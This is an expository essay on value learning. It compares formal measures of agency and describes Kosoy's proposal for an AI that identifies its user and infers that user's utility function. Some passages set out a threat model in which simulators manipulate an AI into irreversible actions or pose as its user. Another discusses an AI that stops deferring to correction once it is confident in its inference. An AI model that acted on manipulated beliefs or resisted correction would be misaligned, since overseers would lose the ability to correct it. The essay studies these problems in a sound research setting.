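The uniform prior over policies works in the example because there are only ten situations. Suppose there are 100, and the choice makes no difference in 20 of them. Then g is 80 for clean squares, which gives a weight of 2⁷⁴, and 100 for the fitted goal. But the person's policy follows a regular pattern, and a short rule might describe it in 20 bits instead of 100. The fitted goal then takes 24 bits and has a weight of 2⁷⁶, so it is four times as probable as clean squares. One reader of Kosoy's proposal raised this problem for a whole human life. If the number of choices a person makes is larger than the number of bits needed to describe their brain, the AI may conclude that their goal is to act exactly as that brain would.

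A simplicity prior over policies avoids this. If the person's policy has a 20-bit description, ξ gives it a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, and g can't exceed 20 for any goal. The weight of the fitted goal is then at most 2⁻⁴. If the policies that are best at getting the squares clean have a combined probability of 2⁻¹⁸, that goal has a g of 18 and a weight of 2¹². *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a related measure of agency that also accounts for the beliefs a policy seems to rely on. Kosoy argues that a utility function that merely rewards following the policy will typically fail under this measure, because describing the function takes about as many bits as describing the policy.

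Description lengths also depend on the language. If some other language needed 13 bits for "clean squares" and still 14 for the fitted goal, the fitted goal would be twice as probable in the original example. Changing the language changes Kosoy's related measure by at most a constant, but a constant can matter a lot when the numbers are small. She doesn't expect the inferred utility function to be stable for arbitrary policies, since there is no standard way to ascribe one to a rock, but she hopes it becomes stable as agency becomes very large. She conjectured that, for perfect agents, two utility functions that produce the same policy must be equivalent in a certain sense, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated and that other versions might be true.

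The definition also depends on which environments are used to compare policies. *Finding Goals in the World Model* considers using the AI's current beliefs about the world, but an agent that is about to die would then have little chance to show competence. The alternative is a simplicity prior over environments, which would favour agents that do well in extremely simple and unrealistic worlds. The project leaves the question open.

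### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs x and outputs y and considers two kinds of explanation. In one, the system is a *device* that follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In the other, it is an *agent* that chooses outputs to serve a goal. If both start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

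P(agent | x, y) = M_agent(y | x) / (M_agent(y | x) + M_device(y | x))

M_device is the probability of the outputs averaged over many possible rules, and M_agent is the same average over possible goals. Each agent in this calculation chooses a best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, where ε takes various values between 0 and 1.

Some cases are easy to judge informally. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a thrown stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve. A neural network that plays the board game Go well is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal takes only a few words to describe. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

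Orseau and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid with walls, four coloured balloons and a triangle that moves up, down, left or right. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in the cell in front of it, or as an agent whose goal is to reach one of the balloons. Even with its limited inputs, the device could follow any of about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

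| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

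The direct trip gives odds of about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent, and the inefficient trip gives about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. For the triangle that changes course, they used a model of agents that occasionally change goals. If the model had assumed a fixed goal, the triangle's score as an agent would have been 92.1, and it would have looked like a device. An AI that ran this test on a person without allowing for changes of mind could fail to recognize the person as an agent.

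The observer assigns the random walk a 92 per cent probability of being a device, but only because it has to choose between two poor explanations. The experiment also considered just four goals, so a triangle with a different goal, such as staying two cells away from the red balloon, might well look like a device.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version that covers every computable rule and goal, but they didn't run it. Its simplicity prior over devices includes the rule "work out the best action for this goal and take it". Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of bits beyond describing it as an agent, however competent it is. They suggest a prior that also penalises long computations. Kosoy's g has a similar limit if ξ is a simplicity prior that ignores running time and the world is simple enough for brute-force planning, because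 a short program can then do as well as any agent.

### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it may classify a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short for any goal to describe it more briefly. They instead define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them, but the rock would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

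Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the squares are icy and it slips the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If someone changes the 0.9 to 0.1, that probability falls to 0.30, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

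The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each of these has a *mechanism* variable, which sets how it depends on the variables that directly influence it. The mechanism for position is the chance of slipping, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter who can change all of these then takes the following steps:

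1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them, and see whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair gives a map of direct influences.
2. Look for a variable V whose mechanism responds to changes in the mechanism of another variable, W. Stop W from affecting anything else, and check that V's mechanism still responds. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not only as a means to something else.
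3. Stop V from affecting anything else, and check that its mechanism no longer responds. If so, the response depends on what V can bring about.
4. Label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that are linked in this way belong to the same agent.

The mouse's decision rule responds to the probability that the cheese is on the right. It stops responding if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, so the choice is a decision and getting the cheese is a utility. The rule also responds to the ice, but only while position affects the mouse's chance of getting the cheese, so position is only a means. An AI that could tell a person's means from their ends would know whether they wanted a clean floor for its own sake or to avoid an allergic reaction.

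Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions. These include that agents respond optimally to every change, and that the experimenter can make each variable depend in any way on the variables that influence it. They work through their examples on paper, without experimental data. A person can adapt to a change after being told about it, but a cat would probably have to learn by trial and error. The experimenter would have to wait for the cat to do so before deciding whether it was an agent.

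Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The trained policy is usually not an agent, but the policy and its training process together are.

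The procedure fails on assistance games, where a human and a robot share one utility function. It assigns all their decisions to a single agent, because it groups decisions by the utilities they serve. This would be awkward for value learning, since the procedure could not distinguish a person from a robot that had adopted that person's goals. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in future work, perhaps by using what each player remembers.

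### Predicting a system from its goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's intentional stance, and measure how much ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict it. For each level of average utility that a policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. They then choose whichever of these policies best predicts the system, and compare its predictions with uniform guessing:

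MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π[Σ (log π*(D | inputs) − log(1/n))]

The name stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options for each decision, and π* ranges over the policies just described. Suppose a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

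In the example with ten situations, MEG comes close to Kosoy's g. If each situation comes up once, the goal of clean squares predicts eight of the person's choices perfectly and doesn't help predict the other two, so its MEG is 8 bits, the same as its g. The fitted goal scores 10 on both measures. But the goal of dirty squares has a MEG of 8 and a g of 0. MacDermott and colleagues count a policy that does as badly as possible as no less goal-directed than one that does as well as possible, since neither is likely to happen by accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

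If the goal is unknown, they search a set of utility functions for the one with the highest score, with no penalty for complexity. Every policy that never chooses at random could get the maximum score if a goal could be fitted to its actions. To prevent this, they let designers restrict the utility functions to variables other than the system's own actions, such as the state of the floor.

They tested MEG in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with the goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. In one test, they replaced a growing share of a good policy's moves with other ones. When the program had to find a utility function itself, the score fell from 26.1 with 10 per cent of moves replaced to 0.09 with 90 per cent replaced. In another test, they kept the policy optimal but made the goal easier to reach.

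| Length of the goal region | Score with the true reward | Score with a utility function found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies would do well. The search finds utility functions that reward only the nearest goal squares, which are harder to reach by accident. These utility functions predict the agent better than the reward it was optimising, so a value learner that relied on them could conclude that the agent didn't want the other goal squares. When the region has only one square, the utility function found by the search scores below the true reward. The search guarantees only a lower bound, and it probably missed a better utility function.

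MEG also has difficulty separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system looks at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. They see this as an advantage because one can find evidence of a goal without looking far into the future. But if the person in the flat cleans only to prevent an allergy, and cleaning affects the allergy only through the dust, they will look at least as interested in the dust as in the allergy. An AI trying to help could then spend its effort on the dust when medicine would work better.

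The score also depends on the situations the system happens to meet. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the world. Kenton and colleagues' test covers changes that haven't happened, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that using MEG on such changes might solve the problem.

### What someone has to choose first

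All four methods need a fairly detailed description of the world before they can find an agent in it.

| Method | What it needs | Does it separate a goal from its opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's g | A process with known inputs and outputs, the effects of other policies, a prior and a description language | Yes, by assuming competence |
| Orseau and colleagues | A system with known inputs and outputs, possible rules and goals, and a model of the environment | Not always |
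| Kenton and colleagues | A list of variables and mechanisms, and a way to change each one | Only by assuming that agents maximise utility |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Variables for decisions and goals, and a way to run other policies | No, unless one adds a sign |

Because Orseau and colleagues' method averages over all values of ε, it can fail to distinguish a system that always takes the better action for a goal from one that always takes the worse action. The two systems fit the goal equally well when every choice is between two actions with immediate results.

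All of the methods start from variables that someone has chosen, not from particles. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables are in the model. If the model leaves out a decision but includes what it directly affects, their procedure labels the effect as the decision. In the flat, the remote control's signal could count as a decision if nobody included the person who pressed the button. They advise choosing variables that one can clearly measure and change, and warn that the level of detail may affect whether the procedure finds any agents. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not require anyone to specify which variables are mechanisms, but it can miss a goal completely if nobody includes the right variable.

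Choosing variables therefore partly settles which part of the world is the human. If the variables are button presses and dust, the tests may find a person who wants a clean floor. If they are sweat and skin temperature, MEG may find a system whose goal is to stay cool. Sweat glands alone are probably not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' standard, because they wouldn't adapt if sweat began to warm the skin. But natural selection would probably have produced different glands in that case, so by the same reasoning as for the thermostat, the glands and natural selection together might count as an agent. That agent's utility would have more to do with copying genes than with anything the person cares about, one of the unwanted answers on Wentworth's list.

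## Picking out the user among all the agents

An agency criterion would find many agents in a full model of the flat. Kosoy has made the most detailed proposal for picking out the *user*, the person the AI is meant to serve. She first called it PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) and later Physicalist Superimitation. It describes the user mainly by their relation to the AI. The user is someone who could have prevented the AI from existing and, in the later version, is also in unusually close contact with it.

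To use this description, the AI needs a model of the world that contains both itself and the user. AIXI, the theoretical agent from the diamond example, doesn't have one, because it models only the process that turns its outputs into its inputs, not itself.

### Bridge rules

Physics describes fields and particles, but an AI's evidence consists of things like camera pixels. A *bridge rule* connects the two by specifying where the observer is in the physical world, how the state of the world determines what the observer sees, and how the observer's outputs affect the world. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, point out that an agent like AIXI has to find a bridge rule as well as the laws of physics, and they expect the rule to take more bits to describe than the laws.

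This weakens the case for a simplicity prior. Scientists favour simple laws, but the laws together with a bridge rule are not simple. Before it sees any data, an agent with this prior considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust in space as a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally hard to describe.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives an example of what can go wrong. Someone throws a towel over the AI's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. The AI's data is consistent with ordinary physics, but it is equally consistent with the hypothesis that a fundamental constant changes whenever all the pixels are black. An agent like AIXI would take this hypothesis seriously, because "all the pixels are black" takes very few bits to describe in terms of observations. A physicist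 would dismiss it, because a camera under a towel is a complicated arrangement of matter and there is no reason for the laws of physics to refer to it.

An agent like AIXI also can't reason about where it came from. People believe the theory of evolution partly because it explains why they exist, and they use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count a theory's explanation of that existence as evidence for the theory.

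One could reply that a bridge rule is just more data to learn, since in theory AIXI's method of prediction makes only a limited number of mistakes before it does as well as any rule of a given length. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical algorithms may learn far more slowly. If an agent has to guess a password, for instance, each extra digit multiplies the number of possibilities by ten. They also note that a few mistakes can cause a disaster if they come at the wrong moment.

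### Which programs the universe runs

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* is Kosoy and Appel's alternative. Its hypotheses describe the world without putting an observer at the centre. The AI knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical world for places where that code is running. The inputs the code receives there are what the AI should expect to see if the hypothesis is true. If the code isn't running anywhere in that world, the AI can more or less ignore the hypothesis. Designers no longer need to add a bridge rule to each hypothesis, because the AI works out its own location.

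The AI therefore needs a way to tell whether a world runs a given program, whatever the program runs on. Kosoy and Appel do this with a calculation they call the *bridge transform*. A world runs a program if the physical facts depend on the program's output, so that a different output would contradict the hypothesis.

A hypothesis here covers pairs (y, x), where y lists the outputs of all programs and x is a state of the physical world. The transform adds a set α to each pair, containing y and any other lists of outputs that the physical facts don't rule out. Replacing y with another list in α must always give something the hypothesis allows. If every list in α gives some program the same output, the physical facts determine that output, and the program is running.

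The simplest case has one program with two possible outputs. Suppose the program is the person's rule for what to do when the vacuum cleaner is on a dirty square, and its outputs are "suck" and "move". Suppose also that the only physical fact the hypothesis describes is whether that square is clean one step later.

| Output of the program | Probability that the square is clean | Probability that it is dirty |
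|---|---|---|
| Suck | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Move | 0 | 1 |

The square is dirty with probability at least 0.1, whatever the output is. The two rows overlap by this amount, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap is the highest probability the transform can give to the program not running. The person's rule is therefore running with probability at least 0.9. If the rows were identical, the hypothesis would give no reason to think the rule was running. If the hypothesis also described whether the suction motor was on, the rows wouldn't overlap, and the rule would certainly be running.

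The method depends on the table not including how likely each output is. An AI that was already certain of the output would have nothing to compare it with. Kosoy explains that with ordinary probabilities, the transform counts more or less every program as always running, just as the answer to "is the universe running 2 + 2?" is always yes. She and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which an agent can hold a set of probability distributions and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the AI knows that a broom works 70 per cent of the time, but knows only that suction works between 60 and 90 per cent of the time. An AI that gave every rate in the range equal weight would expect 75 per cent from suction and choose it. An infra-Bayesian AI would compare the worst cases, 60 per cent for suction and 70 for the broom, and choose the broom.

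Programs also offer a new ontology in which to write values. Kosoy and Appel let an agent's goals depend on which programs run and what they output, instead of on physical states. A diamond maximizer would care about programs that simulate the physics in which its designers defined "diamond", so its goal would still have meaning after it learned about quantum fields. The AI and the user could then have goals about the same things even if their models of physics differed.

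The original theory, however, allowed only a strange class of goals. The transform can show that a program is running but can never show that one isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal a small physical detail that depends on that program. As a result, an agent's goals had to satisfy a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more programs could never make things worse. A selfish agent had to regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and could never regard extra copies of itself as bad. People seem to have preferences that break this rule, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this requirement the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives new definitions that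 remove the requirement.

### From precursors to a plan

The AI can list the agents in any hypothesis by using the bridge transform to find running programs and a criterion such as g to find the agents among them. PreDCA then chooses among these agents using the concept of a *precursor*. An agent H is a precursor of the AI if there is some policy that, had H followed it, would have prevented the AI's source code from running.

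The person who switched the AI on is a precursor, because they could have left it off. So is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and so are distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth long ago. PreDCA narrows the list down in the following steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the world, find all the AI's precursors.
2. Discard the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly neither a human, nor an animal, nor an earlier AI.
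3. In the hypotheses that are left, decide which precursors are human.
4. Infer a utility function for each human.
5. Combine the utility functions and choose the policy that serves the combination best.

The second step is meant to remove hypotheses in which the AI is living in a simulation. Both the second and third steps need a classifier, which Kosoy suggested building from the value of g, the computing resources an agent seems to have, a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. It would label humans "benign" and the other agents in the AI's real past, such as the cat, "irrelevant". It wouldn't need to recognise every simulator, as long as it labelled at least one precursor "malign" in most simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability.

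For the last step, Kosoy considered two ways to combine different hypotheses. The AI could put their utility functions on a common scale and add them up, or it could hold a vote on policies in which each hypothesis's vote is weighted by its prior probability. She left the details open.

The definition of a precursor gives the AI no reason to change the people it serves. If the AI manipulates a person with flashing lights, the manipulated version didn't exist before the AI did, so only the earlier version counts as a precursor. The AI can't create an agent with convenient wishes and serve that agent either, because nothing whose existence depends on the AI's policy can be its precursor. The AI also has no reward button or feedback channel to tamper with, since it infers what people want from its model of the world.

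Kosoy's definition lets the AI learn what a person would do even in situations that never came up. Each agent in the model is a program, which specifies an output for every possible input. If the AI has found the right program, it has the person's whole policy.

### Finding the user by causal contact

PreDCA's precursors include anyone whose choices could have changed history enough to prevent the AI, even medieval farmers and perhaps some of our pre-human ancestors. Kosoy therefore added a way to pick out the user, based on how quickly and how fully an agent and the AI affect each other.

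Suppose the AI takes a random action. The method uses *mutual information*, measured in bits, to calculate how much another agent's later observations reveal about that action. It then measures how soon that agent's response can reach the AI's sensors. For example, the AI in the flat might display one of 16 symbols at random, which takes 4 bits to specify, and beep for half of the symbols.

| Agent | What reaches them | Bits about the symbol | Time until a response reaches the AI |
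|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the screen | The symbol | 4 | 1 second |
| The flatmate in the next room | Whether there was a beep | 1 | 5 seconds |
| An engineer who reads the log | The symbol | 4 | 12 hours |
| The sleeping cat | Nothing | 0 | None |

A rule requiring at least 3 bits and a response within 10 seconds would pick out the person at the screen. It needs both conditions because the engineer learns as much as the person, and the flatmate responds almost as fast. The return path is harder to measure because the AI's camera can't record every nerve signal in the person's brain, whereas the person can see every symbol on the screen. Kosoy suggests setting the time limit so that only the user should be able to meet it, then choosing the agent with the most information passing in both directions.

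*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* bases the 2023 version of the proposal on this idea. For each hypothesis, the AI finds all the agents and looks for one in close enough contact with it early in its history. It discards the hypothesis unless exactly one agent qualifies. If one does, the AI infers that agent's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses. The AI uses only the part of the user's life before it began to influence them, which again removes the incentive to change them.

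The proposal's later name includes the word *superimitation*, which means pursuing the same goals as another agent, but significantly better. In the flat, a superimitator would use its faster computer to find better ways of cleaning the floor than the person has.

If the flatmate is also at the screen when the AI starts, the true hypothesis contains two users. An AI that discards hypotheses with several users would then reject the true one and be left with false ones. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups for later. She warns that the designers would have to set the threshold correctly and make sure that the room contains no other agents, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist accidentally merges with an insect.

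This method also has to determine what counts as an agent's inputs and outputs, which the vacuum log specified in advance. A person's inputs could be light on the retina or signals at the surface of the brain, and their outputs could be muscle movements or something further in. If engineers attached sensors to someone's muscles, the AI might learn to pick out the sensors instead of the muscles. Kosoy hopes that the bridge transform and an agency measure will together determine where the boundary lies, but says she doesn't know how this would work for humans. She speculates that some of a person's inner mental life might count as input and output too.

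### Simulators who pose as the user

Kosoy designed much of the proposal to withstand a threat that follows directly from the problem with bridge rules, though it looks far-fetched. Kosoy and Appel illustrate it with two imaginary AIs. Kappa is in our universe and reasons much as AIXI does. Mu is in another universe, which may be purely hypothetical, and wants to influence ours. Mu can simulate Kappa's surroundings, so Kappa has to consider whether it is in a simulation. Mu designs these simulations to have very short bridge rules.

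Suppose, using invented figures, that the laws of our universe take 500 bits to describe and Kappa's real bridge rule takes another 1,000. The laws of Mu's universe also take 500 bits, but pointing to the simulation's output takes only 200 more. The simulation hypothesis is then 800 bits shorter, so a simplicity prior favours it by 2⁸⁰⁰ to 1. Everything Kappa sees fits both hypotheses, because the simulation copies our world exactly. Mu can then choose when to make the simulation diverge from reality in a way that leads Kappa to do something irreversible in Mu's favour.

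This is a danger even if Mu doesn't exist. Kappa only needs to consider the hypothesis and understand Mu's motives well enough to predict what Mu would reward. The danger arises entirely through Kappa's beliefs, so nobody has to break into its computer.

The simulators could also exploit an AI's search for its user. They would be precursors because they could switch the simulation off. If they read the AI's outputs directly from memory, before the simulated person saw anything on the screen, they would also look like the agent in closest contact with the AI. An AI that accepted the simulation hypothesis would then work for them.

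In the original PreDCA, the classifier was supposed to recognise the simulators and discard the hypothesis. After adding user detection, Kosoy suggested that the proposal might not need one. To fool an AI that watches its user closely, a simulation has to compute how the user responds to everything the AI does. A world that does this runs the user's program, so the user also exists in that world and is in close contact with the AI. The simulators can't take the user's place, and if their contact with the AI is close enough for them to count as a second user, the AI discards the hypothesis.

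Kosoy turned this argument into what she calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. According to the conjecture, two agents in the same universe will come to hold similar beliefs if they both reason in the infra-Bayesian physicalist way, start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. The AI would then accept a simulation hypothesis only if its user had equally good reason to accept it.

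AIXI-like agents would not agree in this way. If Alice is much more influential than Bob, simulators have more reason to target her, so she would take the hypothesis that she is in a simulation more seriously than he would take the same hypothesis about himself. Even if both believed they were in simulations, each would think the simulators were interested in them in particular. For physicalist agents, a simulation made for Alice also runs Bob, provided she observes him closely enough, so Bob should expect to find himself in it as often as she does.

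The conjecture applies to the user only if people are also physicalist agents, which Kosoy considers unclear. In an early sketch, she thought it might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular, because the AI is supposed to get its utility function from the user through this process. She said this might make the whole thing "a useless tautology", though there might be a way to resolve it.

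### A critique and Kosoy's replies

An online critique of PreDCA and the discussion that followed tested several of these arguments. The critic first questioned whether the bridge transform finds the programs that are running. One program might try to show that a mathematical theory is consistent, while another tries to show that it is inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a world that runs only the first also has physical facts that depend on the output of the second. The transform therefore can't distinguish the two programs.

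Kosoy answered that it doesn't have to, because if a program is an uploaded human, any program that does exactly the same thing is one too. In the critic's next, more troubling version of the example, one program searches for a proof that the theory is consistent. Another simulates a room in which a computer gives a person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory, and outputs whether the person screamed. If exactly one search must succeed before a deadline, either program's output can be worked out from the other's. The critic asked whether a computer running the first program would then contain a suffering human.

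Kosoy said no, because a simulated person produces many more outputs than that one bit, and the physical facts about a computer doing a mathematical search don't depend on those other outputs. The transform would not find the person running there. The critic accepted this. The reply shows that a single shared answer isn't enough to create a person by accident, but it relies on the AI looking for programs as detailed as a human being.

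The critic also worried that the AI would still have to search an enormous space of hypotheses and rule out the dangerous ones, and that simulators could disguise themselves in too many ways for any procedure to catch them all. Kosoy compared this to cryptography, where some protocols are provably safe against every attack, given certain assumptions, even though the number of possible attacks is vast. Variety alone therefore doesn't make a defence impossible. She hopes for a similar theorem but doesn't yet have one.

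The critic suggested that simulators could slow down the contact between the AI and its user by making tiny changes in places the AI can't observe precisely, such as parts of the user's brain. The user would then respond later and fall outside the threshold. Kosoy replied that the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including how quickly the user responds. If the signals took slightly longer, the user would still be inside the threshold.

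Kosoy was more concerned that the simulation might contain only a coarse version of the user, good enough to fool the AI's camera but too crude for the agency criterion to recognise. The AI would then find the simulators but not the user. She suggested extending the definition so that coarse simulations of agents also count as candidates. She also thought the problem might disappear by itself if any coarse agent turned out to be a real agent with a similar goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a crude simulation may not work anyway, since it has to be one the AI can't tell from reality.

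Extending the definition would create another problem. A flatmate who knows the user well can predict much of what the user will do, so the flatmate's brain may also contain something like a coarse simulation of the user. The designers would need a definition that includes the simulated user but excludes other people's ideas of the user.

The critic also asked whether every threat would take the form of a hypothesis. A practical AI can't check all hypotheses one by one, so it would use shortcuts to search for good ones, and a harmful process might develop within those shortcuts. Kosoy replied that the AI would have to use a learning algorithm that people had proved, or at least had good reason to believe, would find the right hypothesis with high probability. Much of the safety problem would then lie in designing such an algorithm, which nobody has done yet.

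Kosoy and the critic also disagreed about ethics. The critic feared that an AI following the utility functions of today's people would make some of their civilisation's quirks permanent. Even if those people wanted to leave room for moral progress, the AI could misread many of their habits as values. Kosoy said she didn't think such "lock-in" was a meaningful concern. As the critic understood her, what matters is what people want now, which may well include a future in which people keep developing. That answers the worry about making today's real values permanent, but it doesn't help if the AI has inferred the wrong ones.

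### When the AI stops asking

One of the three main concerns Kosoy listed about her original proposal is that the definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. To test whether an engineer is a precursor, the AI has to consider what would have happened if the engineer hadn't built it. If the hypothesis already implies that the engineer builds the AI, adding "the engineer doesn't build it" produces a contradiction. The test then gives no usable answer, and the AI could miss the most obvious precursor. Kosoy suggested also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open, but she said only further mathematical research could make her confident in the definition.

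Another concern was that she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, because it would need knowledge from outside computer science. She later came to think that user detection makes the classifier unnecessary, which would remove this problem, but only if the argument about simulators is correct.

Her remaining concern is that the AI may stop deferring to its users. Once it is confident enough that it has found the right people and knows what they want, it will defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. If the person wants to stay in charge of the cleaning, the AI will let them if it has inferred this wish correctly, but otherwise it has no separate reason to obey.

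Kosoy doesn't think deference is the right goal for AI design, because she finds the concept too vague to formalise. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead calls an AI aligned if it maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI starts from these beliefs but can make better decisions than the user because it has more evidence. A rational person choosing among AIs would pick one like this, because they would expect no other AI to do better.

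That argument assumes that the AI has the right utility function. Kosoy's formula inferred that the person who mixed up the two buttons wanted a dirty floor. An AI with access to the person's whole policy might avoid this error by also considering how they would complain about the dirt. But if the inference still came out wrong, an actual complaint wouldn't correct it, because the AI would already have taken that output of the policy into account. Christiano's narrow value learner could find out about the buttons by asking.

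Kosoy suggests some partial remedies. People could use interpretability tools, which show what is going on inside an AI, to check its conclusions before relying on it. She also thinks one could combine the proposal with what she calls the Hippocratic principle, which is meant to keep an AI from making catastrophic mistakes out of ignorance. Neither remedy would make the AI generally willing to accept correction.

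### Proofs and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel have proved many basic properties of the bridge transform, mostly for worlds with finitely many states. The transform always gives an answer, and applying it to its own result adds nothing new. Making a hypothesis more precise never loses information about which programs are running, and neither does moving from a description in terms of objects to one in terms of atoms. These results support the claim that the transform measures something real about a hypothesis.

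Kosoy and Appel don't show that an AI could learn a good hypothesis in a reasonable time. They say that they haven't proved better learning guarantees than those for AIXI-like agents. They also say that their definition of what would happen if the agent followed a different policy is tentative, because only one result so far supports it.

The part that picks out the user is less developed than the physics. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* described it in 2023 as an informal model. Kosoy planned to turn it into a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions and then make the assumptions more realistic, but she gave priority to more basic problems about learning and agency. The agreement conjecture is also informal, and even proving it would not show that the agency measure finds people or that it finds the right wishes in them.

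Kosoy now calls the physical theory Formal Computational Realism and the proposal for value learning Computational Superimitation. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she described the work on monotonicity as potentially very important, because monotonicity had been by far the biggest problem with the theory and therefore with the proposal. She also reported that Gergely Szűcs had applied the theory to quantum mechanics, and that there were new results on learning and on how several agents can reach agreements. She was then looking for a language for hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the real world but simple enough for a computer to plan with. She had some preliminary results, but said that the problem was still very much open.

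## When people do not fit the definition of an agent

After finding its user, an AI still has to express what that person wants as a utility function, and perhaps no utility function fits a whole person well. Charlie Steiner argues this in *Humans aren't agents – what then for value learning?*, starting with a thermostat that has a sensor, a dial and a furnace switch. The thermostat acts as if it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. If someone blocks the upstairs vents, it does nothing about them, and now acts as if it only wants the downstairs to be warm. One can keep correcting the description until the thermostat "wants" to raise its output signal whenever one voltage is lower than another, but by then the word "wants" adds nothing to a description of the circuit.

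Steiner thinks the goal that best describes a person's behavior depends on the environment, and he uses himself as an example. In the surroundings where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If there were Doritos, he would eat those, so a better description is that he wants things that taste good. If someone pumped heroin into his brain, he would seek more of it, and anatomy and chemistry would predict this better than taste. Each description works in a limited range of environments, and he denies that any of them captures what he really wants. An agency criterion such as Kosoy's g scores goals over some set of environments, so adding environments with Doritos can change which goal scores best. An ambitious value learner would also create new environments, where its description of people may stop working.

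### Conflicts inside a person

Economists treat a preference as a black box that takes in the state of a person and the world and returns a decision. Sotala argues that this model can't represent inner conflict. A drug addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, but his choices show only that he takes it.

In a test called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. An AI that inferred goals from competence would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. The researchers didn't report how the children reacted, but Sotala presumes that the children weren't happy.

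Sotala also distinguishes wanting from liking, which involve separate brain processes. An intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. He suspects that the most important values involve liking, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. If he is right, an AI that observes only people's choices may learn about cravings they would be glad to lose.

A utility function over histories can represent some of this, because histories can include mental states. It could give a low score to any history in which the addict craves the drug. But to infer that score, the AI would have to treat his choices as mistakes and his regret as evidence of what he values, which requires a human model with some account of his mental states.

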